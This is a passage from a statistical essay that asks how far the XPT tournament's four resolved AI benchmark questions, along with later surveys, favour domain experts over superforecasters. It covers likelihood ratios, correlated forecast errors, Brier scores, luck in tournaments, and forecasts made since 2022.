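| 0.3 | 0.12% | 1.5% | 12 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43% | 3.1% | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.0% | 5.3% | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 7.9% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The two methods agree fairly well, though scaling always gives the lower ratio. At a correlation of 1, scaling gives the whole set the weight of one average question, so the ratio is 2.8. The joint calculation gives the set the weight of the gold-medal question, which happens to separate the groups more than any other question.

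Scaling and the joint probability use different correlations, even though these share a column here. Scaling uses the correlation that the judge believes the errors have, while the joint probability uses the one that the forecasters had in mind. The two groups may also have had different correlations in mind. If domain experts assumed 0.7 and superforecasters 0.3, the ratio would be 43, but with those values swapped it would be only 1.4. At the extremes, experts who thought the results independent would lose by a factor of 11 to superforecasters who thought them perfectly dependent. If the groups' beliefs were swapped, the experts would win by a factor of about 2,800 (own calculations).

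We therefore can't strictly tell from the single-question forecasts even which group did better on the four results as a set. But only a large difference in the groups' beliefs about correlation would reverse the ranking, and I see no reason to expect one in that direction. If anything, the domain experts were more likely to know that one new model can set records on several tests, which would have raised their joint probability for the four results.

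A ratio of 3.7 is a reasonable working figure for the four questions. It is the lowest ratio from the joint calculation when both groups assumed the same correlation, and it lies in the middle of the scaled ratios for a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9. A judge who began with no preference would end at 79% for the domain experts instead of 98.5%. One who began at 4:1 for the superforecasters would end close to undecided, at 48% for the domain experts instead of 94%.

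However, the estimate of 3.7, which assumes perfect dependence, is based entirely on the IMO question. If a few experts had answered differently and their group figure had been 5% instead of 8.6%, the estimate would be 2.2. The scaled ratios are less sensitive to a single answer, which is a good reason to consider both calculations.

### Why a t-test makes the result look certain

Someone who distrusts all these assumptions might prefer an ordinary significance test such as a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two forecasters on the same questions is too large to be luck. The four log ratios are 0.83, 1.24, 0.77 and 1.32. Their mean is 1.04, their standard deviation is 0.28, and the standard error of the mean is 0.28/√4 = 0.14. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives t of about 7.5. With only four questions, a value above 3.18 is significant at the usual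 5% level, and 7.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 (own calculations).

The t-test result looks strong for such a small sample because the four log ratios are similar. A t-test treats the mean as more precise when the values are closer together, which is right for independent observations. But these values are similar because they reflect the same disagreement. Superforecasters expected slower progress than domain experts did on every question, and progress was fast, so every ratio favours the experts by a factor of two to four. The test can't account for how the ratios would have come out in a slower period.

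If none of the four results had happened, superforecasters would have won on all four, treated as yes-or-no questions, by factors of 1.15, 1.24, 1.41 and 1.07. The same test then gives t of about 3.2 in their favour, which just passes the 5% threshold (own calculation). The test would therefore have produced a statistically significant winner whether all four results happened or none did.

The equal-correlation formula shows how far to correct it. Correlation makes the mean less certain and also makes the observations cluster together, so the test goes wrong twice. The spread between questions reflects only σ²(1 − ρ), while the true variance of the mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. To allow for both effects, we multiply t by

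√[(1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)].

The t-statistic of 7.5 falls to 3.3 if the correlation between the log ratios is 0.5, to 2.3 if it is 0.7, and to 1.2 if it is 0.9. The result stops being significant once the correlation passes about 0.53 (own calculations). We can't determine from the four log ratios whether it does, because a shift that they all share doesn't change the differences between them.

### What benchmark scores suggest about the correlation

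Several recent studies have measured how strongly AI benchmark scores correlate. Most use factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, or a close relative, principal component analysis. Researchers use both methods to find a few underlying quantities that account for many scores.

In Krakauer's data, eight benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, had an average correlation of 0.82, and every pair was positively correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026, some of which test paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Older studies found somewhat weaker relationships.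 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites one study that found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, and another in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

Scores on tests that look specialised also depend heavily on this general ability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks meant to test whether models understand the physical world. Ranking models along the main axis of variation in these benchmarks gave nearly the same order as doing so for nine general benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The paper concludes that general capability accounts for roughly half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks.

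Studies like these often report the share of the variance that the first principal component explains. If every pair of the n tests has the same correlation ρ, this share equals [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, and 1 divided by the share is the effective number of tests.

| Source | Benchmarks | First component's share | Effective number of benchmarks (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 92% | 1.1 |
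| Krakauer, models from September 2024 on | 4 | 64% | 1.6 |
| Zhu | 12 | 79.4% | 1.3 |
| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | 12 | 55.2% | 1.8 |

Each of these sets of benchmarks gives less information than two independent benchmarks would. If forecast errors were as correlated as the scores, ρ would be between about 0.5 and 0.9, and the XPT's four questions would give as much information as 1.1 to 1.6 independent ones.

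Some pairs of the four questions are probably more correlated than others. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fits benchmark scores well, but that scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlate more than that factor predicts. It attributes the extra correlation to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. MATH and MMLU may overlap in the same way.

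The gold medal may be less closely tied to the others. Krakauer's drop from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of models that work through problems at length before answering. In the later data, reasoning benchmarks such as MATH may split from knowledge-recall benchmarks such as MMLU. The IMO result came from that later period and depends heavily on reasoning. But Krakauer's last group has only four models, and he cautions that this is too few to confirm the split.

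### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Benchmark studies compare the scores of different models, while a forecast error compares the best score on a given date with what somebody expected in 2022. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore be strongly correlated even if the forecast errors are not. If everyone had known that MATH scores would rise by ten points a year and MMLU scores by five, apart from small, unrelated fluctuations, the scores would be almost perfectly correlated across models from several years, because later models would be better at both. But forecasters would have allowed for the trend, so their errors would consist only of the fluctuations and would be uncorrelated.

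Krakauer himself warns that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. To correct for this trend, Zhu subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicts and analysed what was left. This lowered the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also describes Kearns's analysis of an older leaderboard, in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, four questions would be worth 1.6 independent ones, and the scaled ratio would be 5.5 (own calculation).

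These adjusted figures are closer to what we need, but they can err in either direction. Zhu points out that the part of a score aligned with the release date contains real progress. Some of that progress surprised people, so removing all of it also removes part of the common surprise. The remaining variation comes largely from differences between models released at about the same time, such as large and small ones. These differences would produce a strong general factor even if the best scores had matched the forecasts exactly.

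Forecasters' own reasoning can also make their errors correlated. As we saw, some participants expected a shortage of text to keep models small. That belief would have lowered all their AI forecasts, and anyone who exaggerated the problem would have been too pessimistic even on benchmarks that had little else in common. So I think the errors were at least as correlated as the adjusted scores, though no one has measured this.

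Estimating ρ directly would require forecasts on the same kinds of questions from several separate periods. These would show whether AI systems that beat expectations on mathematics in a given year also tended to beat them on exam questions and reading. Steinhardt's earlier contest provides one more period, and its forecasts were also too low on both MATH and MMLU. But two periods are far too few to estimate a correlation, and a lasting bias among the forecasters would produce the same pattern. Until data from more periods are available, the range of 0.5 to 0.9 for ρ is an assumption based partly on the benchmark studies and partly on judgement. Over that range, the likelihood ratio is between about 3 and 7.

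## Separating relative from absolute accuracy

The likelihood ratio of 3.7 only compares the two groups with each other, so the better group's forecasts could still be poor. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no events, the average Brier score was 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for domain experts (own calculation). Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.25. This benchmark is a little unfair, because nobody would give 50% to every narrow range of benchmark scores. Even so, both groups' forecasts were bad in absolute terms, though the domain experts were much more accurate than the superforecasters.

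Absolute accuracy matters because Bayes' rule with only two candidates divides all the trust between them. Suppose a judge in 2022 had also considered a third forecaster, who expected much faster progress and would have given the four results together a 50% chance. She starts with 45% on each group and 10% on this third view. Assuming the four results were perfectly dependent, superforecasters gave them a 2.3% chance together and domain experts gave them 8.6%. She should end with about 10% on the superforecasters, 39% on the domain experts and 50% on the third view (own calculation from assumed starting weights). She still trusts domain experts 3.7 times as much as superforecasters, but half of her trust now lies outside both groups. Anyone can invent a suitable third forecaster once the results are known, so the 10% has to be a weight she would have defended beforehand.

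### What cancels from a paired difference

A paired comparison scores two forecasters on the same questions and subtracts one score from the other, question by question. This removes the part of the score that depends only on how unpredictable the question was. For an event with true probability p, Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, writes the expected squared-error score of a forecast q as

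p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Even a forecaster who knew the true probability could not avoid the first term. It is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we subtract one forecaster's score from another's.

A common surprise doesn't drop out so easily. Let s be the superforecasters' probability for an event and d the domain experts', and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The superforecasters' Brier score minus the domain experts' is

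(X − s)² − (X − d)² = (d − s)(2X − s − d).

A positive value means that the domain experts did better. The expression still depends on the outcome X. If an unforeseen development makes the event happen, the superforecasters' score goes from s² to (1 − s)², which is worse by 1 − 2s. The domain experts' score gets worse by 1 − 2d. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses "exposure" for how strongly a forecaster's score depends on the outcome. The two groups are equally exposed only if s = d. Otherwise the surprise changes the difference between their scores by 2(d − s).

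The surprise cancelled in the previous section, which subtracted the groups' errors, but it generally remains when their scores are subtracted. Scores are squared errors, and E² − F² = (E − F)(E + F), where E and F are the two groups' errors. E − F is the gap between the two forecasts, and E + F contains the surprise twice.

Over several questions, a surprise can still leave the difference between two groups' scores unchanged if the gaps between their forecasts point in different directions. Suppose one group gives two events 20% and 30%, the other gives them 30% and 20%, and a single development makes both happen. Each group's average score is then 0.565, compared with 0.065 if neither event had happened. Both groups look much worse in absolute terms, but the difference between them is still zero.

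On the XPT's four AI questions, the gaps were all in the same direction. The table gives the average Brier scores for the actual results and for a hypothetical slower period in which none of the four events had happened. These are our own calculations, which again treat each question as a yes-or-no event.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four results | 0.014 | 0.076 | Superforecasters, by 0.063 |
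| All four results | 0.819 | 0.584 | Domain experts, by 0.235 |

Fast progress worsened superforecasters' scores by 0.81 and domain experts' by 0.51. This 0.30 difference turned a small lead for superforecasters into a large one for domain experts. The speed of AI progress surprised both groups, and they had also disagreed about it, so a fast period was bound to favour whichever group expected faster progress.

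The domain experts still deserve credit for being closer to the truth on the point in dispute, however far from it they were. By Aldous's formula, the group with the higher forecast should expect to win whenever the true probability is above the midpoint of the two forecasts, and on these questions the midpoint averaged about 17%. We can infer from the domain experts' lead that such results were probably more likely than that, but not whether a well-informed forecaster in 2022 should have said 30%, which would make the domain experts nearly right, or 95%, which would make them badly wrong.

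### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Over the full set of resolved questions, the domain experts' lead disappears. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time (own calculation). A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

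These figures all measure relative accuracy. If every participant had missed a question by the same wide margin, nobody's position relative to the others would have changed.

FRI's comparison of participants with two simple algorithms is closer to a test of absolute accuracy. One algorithm forecast no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. FRI attributes this to the many questions about improbable events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. A no-change forecast would have missed the rapid progress on the AI benchmarks, so it must have made up for that on other subjects.

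Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly 1 standard deviation, more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

Two groups can score equally over 38 questions even if one has a large lead on four of them. Domain experts led by an average of 0.235 in Brier score on the four AI questions. Superforecasters would have needed an average lead of only 0.028 on the other 34 to draw level overall (own calculation, which weights all questions equally; FRI's scoring may not).

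A lead that small would be hard to distinguish from luck. Assuming the questions are independent, MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation below δ/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 34 questions, two standard deviations could be as much as 0.034, more than the 0.028 that superforecasters needed.

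Many of the 38 questions also did little to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Over many such questions, a good forecaster and a mediocre one would score almost the same. The two groups' similar overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they are equally skilled, and it doesn't contradict the domain experts' lead on AI.

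### Whether experts simply expect fast change

Specialists may have gained that lead only because they expect any new technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. If so, they should do worse than superforecasters on technologies that progressed slowly. The two climate technology questions mentioned earlier allow a rough test.

| Question, for 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Size of each miss (own calculation) |
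|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 | 1.7 times and 2.1 times |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 32 times and 60 times |

The domain experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both climate questions, and their forecasts were less accurate. They also expected faster change on all four AI questions, which makes six technology questions out of six. If the direction of each disagreement were a coin toss, all six would go the same way one time in 32. But the AI questions largely share one cause, and counting them as a single question raises the chance to one in four. FRI also highlighted the climate results because they were surprising, so they are not a random sample.

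Specialists' misses on climate could outweigh their successes on AI for someone rating them on new technology in general. FRI's summary gives only medians for these questions, so calculating a likelihood ratio requires assumptions about how uncertain each group was. Suppose both groups' forecasts followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for hydrogen, a group would be about 95% sure that the cost lay within a factor of 2.7 of its median, and the result would favour superforecasters by 1.9. A standard deviation of 1.5 for carbon capture gives a ratio of 2.9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5.5 in the superforecasters' favour, compared with 3.7 in the domain experts' favour on AI. Changing the carbon capture standard deviation to 1 would raise the combined ratio to 20, and changing it to 2 would lower it to 3.4 (own calculations).

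However, different experts answered the two sets of questions. FRI compares superforecasters with experts working in their own fields, so the AI specialists who gave 21.4% on MATH were not the people who expected hydrogen at $3.50. The climate results therefore can't show that AI specialists are biased, but they are relevant to the broader claim that people who work on a technology tend to overestimate its progress, perhaps because optimists are more likely to enter the field. Two climate questions are not enough to establish that claim, though a judge who already believed it could reasonably discount the AI specialists' lead somewhat.

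The results are more informative about the superforecasters, because the same pool of people made the forecasts in both fields. Their forecasts were too low on AI and too high on climate technology, so they don't doubt all new technology. Raising all their technology forecasts in response to the AI results would have made their hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts less accurate.

To separate knowledge from enthusiasm, we would need AI questions on which progress turned out to be slow. If AI specialists had expected both the slow and the fast results, enthusiasm could not explain their record. All four published AI results came from fast progress, so they cannot test this.

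### The small number of domain experts

Very few AI specialists answered the computing questions, and the same was true of some others. Hadshar reports that nine domain experts forecast the date of the first advanced AI system, compared with 32 to 34 superforecasters. Only five experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Both questions are still open, and FRI's summary doesn't give these counts for the four resolved benchmarks.

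The median of nine answers is the fifth-highest. If the nine people who answered were a random sample of AI specialists, the 96% confidence interval for the median specialist's view would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. For 33 superforecasters, an interval with about the same confidence runs from the 11th answer to the 23rd (own calculations).

A question about economic growth shows how unstable such small groups can be. FRI asked, in the tournament and again in a follow-up survey, for the chance that world output would be more than 15% above its previous peak in some year before 2100. Hadshar compares the two sets of forecasts from people who took part in both.

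| Group | Median in the tournament | Median in the follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 answers) | 3% (78 answers) |
| Domain experts | 25% (5 answers) | 5% (23 answers) |

In the survey, which more people answered, the domain experts' median fell to a fifth of its tournament value, while the superforecasters' barely changed. The domain experts' median was nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament but less than twice as high in the survey. Sample size may not fully explain the change, because the survey offered no incentives and forecasters didn't discuss their answers. ChatGPT also came out while FRI was running the survey, though that seems more likely to have raised the experts' estimates than lowered them.

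Recruiting more experts would give a better estimate of what AI specialists believed in 2022. It would not provide any more outcomes to compare with those beliefs. If a thousand specialists had forecast the MATH score, there would still be only one MATH score. We can write the variance of the domain experts' measured lead roughly as

Q/N + F/n,

where N is the effective number of independent questions and n is the number of experts. Q is how much the lead varies from question to question, and F is how much it varies with which experts happen to answer. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

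At an error correlation of 0.7, the four AI questions are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. If Q and F are assumed to be equal, asking 900 experts instead of nine would reduce the standard deviation of the measured lead by about 6%, while doubling the effective number of questions would reduce it by 25% (own calculation). Adding experts would still be useful because it makes the medians steadier, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

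### How luck orders forecasters

Differences in skill have surprisingly small effects on scores. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone whose forecasts are ten percentage points off. When the true probability is 50%, the error worsens the second person's score by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck changes her score on a single question by about 0.1. She still has a 16% chance of beating the first person over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Over four questions, her chance is 5 in 16, or 31% (own calculation).

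MacKay's mathematics department at York ran a forecasting tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002 in average Brier score, ahead of a colleague who had been submitting bookmakers' odds. His rule of thumb is that the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is above 0.02, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

Aldous simulated a tournament in which many people compete on 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant has a fixed typical error. One with an error of 10 percentage points, for example, answers 10 points too high or too low, at random, on every question.

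When only two contestants compete, the more accurate one usually wins, as most people would expect. Someone with a typical error of 10 points beats someone with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. Over four questions, this would fall to about 56%, assuming luck averages out at the usual rate (own calculation).

With 300 contestants whose errors range evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never win. Aldous calls this the prediction tournament paradox. The best forecasters all give nearly the true probabilities, so they all get nearly the same score. Contestants in the middle give more varied answers and do worse on average, but in a large field a few of them beat everyone else because they happen to err towards what actually occurs on most questions.

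Even a small field produces such winners when there are only four questions. Suppose the true probabilities are all 50%, and 30 reckless contestants each answer 10% or 90% at random. There is an 86% chance that at least one leans the right way on all four. That contestant's average Brier score would be 0.01, while a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would get 0.25 (own calculation). Trusting the views on extinction of the XPT participants who did best on the four AI results would risk relying on reckless forecasters who got lucky.

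Aldous's result depends on how he models the contestants. The paradox weakens when nobody is very accurate. With errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters are more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. He also assumes that errors are independent across questions and contestants, but he warns that real contestants who see the same evidence would tend to err in the same direction.

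That kind of shared error describes the XPT better. In another simulation, half the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. When events happened about as often as expected, one of the most accurate contestants usually won. When the outcomes were unbalanced, some of the biased contestants did better by luck. A run of unexpectedly fast AI progress unbalances the outcomes in this way, favouring people who lean towards high forecasts whether or not they have good reasons.

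The XPT's main comparison is between two groups, so the paradox applies to it less than to a search for the best individual. Having few questions is still a problem, and recent contests between people and AI forecasting programs show how large it can be. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses a tournament that Metaculus ran in spring 2026. According to Metaculus, its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by an average of 1.25 points a question, on a paired score where 0 means equal accuracy. The professionals had answered 99 of the tournament's 297 questions. If the teams were equally good, the professionals would get a lead at least this large about one time in four (p = 0.247). With the same average lead and the same variation between questions, it would take about 840 questions for the lead to reach two standard errors (own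 calculation).

A larger gap is much easier to detect. Metaculus found that the professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, with a p-value of 0.00001. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered eleven programs that used the same language model with different search tools, and found that noise could explain the differences in their scores. In a recent round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, people took the top two places and a program came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* attributes much of that ranking to luck and calls the result a statistical tie.

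The domain experts' lead on the XPT's AI questions was large enough to detect from only four results. So few questions would not have shown a modest difference in skill, whichever group was better.

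## Adding later forecasts and choosing better questions

A judge can also get more results from forecasts made since 2022, and these can be more informative than extra questions from the tournament. By 2023 every serious forecaster had seen AI beat expectations on MATH and MMLU, and could raise their next forecast. A forecaster who was much too low the first time may have been unlucky, but making the same error after that warning probably means their method is faulty.

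Compare two imaginary forecasters. For the sound one, results exceed her 90th percentile one time in ten, as they should. The slow one always expects one standard deviation too little progress, so results exceed his 90th percentile 39% of the time. Suppose that errors on questions from the same period have a correlation of 0.7, and that errors in different periods are independent. (These are assumptions, and the figures below are our own calculations from them.)

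| Result above the 90th percentile | Probability if the forecaster is sound | Probability if the forecaster is slow | Likelihood ratio for "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one | 10% | 39% | 3.9 |
| Another in the same period | 47% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Another in a new period | 10% | 39% | 3.9 |

Two high results multiply the odds that the forecaster is slow by 5.7 if they come from the same period and by 15 if they come from different periods.

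A new period starts when people make new forecasts, not when old ones resolve. AI reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025, but the XPT participants had made their IMO forecasts in 2022, with the same knowledge they used for MATH, so they had no chance to show that they had learned anything. Treating periods as independent is also a simplification. If progress speeds up permanently, people may forecast too low twice before anyone can tell a lasting change from one unusually fast year.

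### Steinhardt's forecasts, 2021 to 2023

The Hypermind contest that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 gave forecasters an early warning and then a second chance to predict. It offered a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark, spread over four years. Besides MATH and MMLU, it included two computer vision benchmarks. According to *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), video recognition improved slightly faster than the forecasters predicted, and resistance to images altered to fool the system improved slightly more slowly. Their large errors in the first year were only on the language model benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

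Steinhardt suspected these forecasters might not have been good enough, so he also paid Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and its interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. In June 2022, a model scored 50.3%, which was already around the group's 75th percentile for 2026.

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after that result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, so they had at least as much information. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range for the second year running.

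The XPT participants are harder to rank because FRI asked them about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared their 2024 forecasts with Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the domain experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. His ranking of the XPT groups was provisional because he based it on Metaculus's forecasts rather than on outcomes.

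The MATH question has since resolved, and the probability FRI published for the outcome seems to conflict with Steinhardt's figures. Steinhardt gives the experts' 95th percentile as 95%, and the best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%. That implies the experts saw only about a 5% chance of a score that high or higher, but FRI reports that they gave the outcome 21.4%. FRI may have grouped a wide range of scores together, combined individual forecasts differently or resolved the question with another score. This makes the ratio of 2.3 for MATH less certain than it looked. It doesn't affect the working ratio of 3.7 for all four questions, which comes from the IMO forecasts.

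Cotra and Piper concluded from this history that machine learning researchers had improved in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The first-year evidence about researchers was Steinhardt's informal impressions of himself and his colleagues. For the second year, there were two forecasts by Steinhardt and a provisional look at the XPT's experts, who were volunteers with a small financial incentive. Steinhardt suspects that selection and effort explain part of the improvement.

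The superforecasters in the two years were also different people. The XPT's superforecasters did respond to the warning. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, and they raised it greatly, though not enough, after taking the June 2022 result into account. Only Hypermind's group clearly failed a second time, and only on MMLU. A participant in both contests commented that Hypermind's traders seemed less informed and that, as he recalled, its interface in the first year had limited how wide a forecast could be.

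### The AI 2025 survey

A much larger group made forecasts around the end of 2024, when the surprises of 2022 and 2023 were common knowledge. They answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the answers.

The 421 respondents mostly came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, so they selected themselves. Almost three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some well-known forecasters took part, but the respondents as a group were neither superforecasters nor a representative sample of domain experts.

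All five benchmark questions have resolved. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
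| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and somewhat too low on OSWorld. Cybench was the only benchmark where progress greatly exceeded the median forecast. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and suspects two causes for the low Cybench forecast. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that laboratories would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

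The ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average (own calculation), which is what a well-calibrated crowd would achieve. This is weaker evidence than hundreds of independent ranges would provide, because there were only five results, all from the same year. If a large surprise in 2025 had affected all five, most of the ranges would have missed.

The accuracy on FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on that benchmark from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked respondents had answered before the announcement and 275 afterwards. The combined median was so close to the result because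 the two groups' errors partly cancelled. But the second group revised sharply, as forecasters should after a surprise, and ended up with a smaller error.

Respondents were less accurate on the survey's other questions. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

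Respondents whose timelines for advanced AI extended past 2030 scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions than those with shorter timelines, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). A person's score on one year of benchmarks was therefore a poor guide to whether to believe their timeline.

### FRI's expert panel

FRI now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which compares the answers of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists with those of superforecasters and the public. Like the XPT's experts, LEAP's are not a random sample of their fields, but FRI recruited them for their standing instead of relying on enthusiasts to sign up.

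Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, FRI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. The question hasn't formally resolved, but later results can only raise the best score, and FRI says it will resolve at 33% or more.

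The score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number solved by any model. If the 15 problems were a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's success rate would run from about 15% to 58% (own calculation). Even the bottom of that interval is slightly above the experts' forecast for 2026, so the forecast was very probably too low, but it is much less clear whether it was wrong by a few points or by forty.

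The Forecasting Research Institute's second near-term question was about time horizons, a measure used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given success rate, where length is the time human experts take. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the longest 80% time horizon by the end of that year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

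That is above the public's median and just below the medians of the experts and superforecasters, so it isn't yet a miss for either of those groups, with more than seven months of the year left. But either they expected very little further progress before December, or they answered before 8 May without knowing that such a model was coming.

When choosing between the two groups, the similarity of their forecasts matters more than their error. If each group's forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.4, a final result of 6 hours, far above both medians, would favour superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (own calculation). In 2022, superforecasters gave the AI results less than half the probability that domain experts did. Here their median was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected the first 8-hour time horizon in 2028, while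 the experts expected it in 2030.

The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more than the experts. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, FRI asked both groups to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. LEAP's superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in the XPT, so this doesn't prove that any individual learned from the earlier errors. But someone who trusts superforecasters less because of their 2022 AI forecasts shouldn't assume that today's superforecasters still make the same errors.

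### Todd's scoring in October 2026

Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, makes the broadest claim about recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scored forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

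Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and he puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. FRI's figure of 33% is for one set of hard problems, and the two figures may not be directly comparable. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July.

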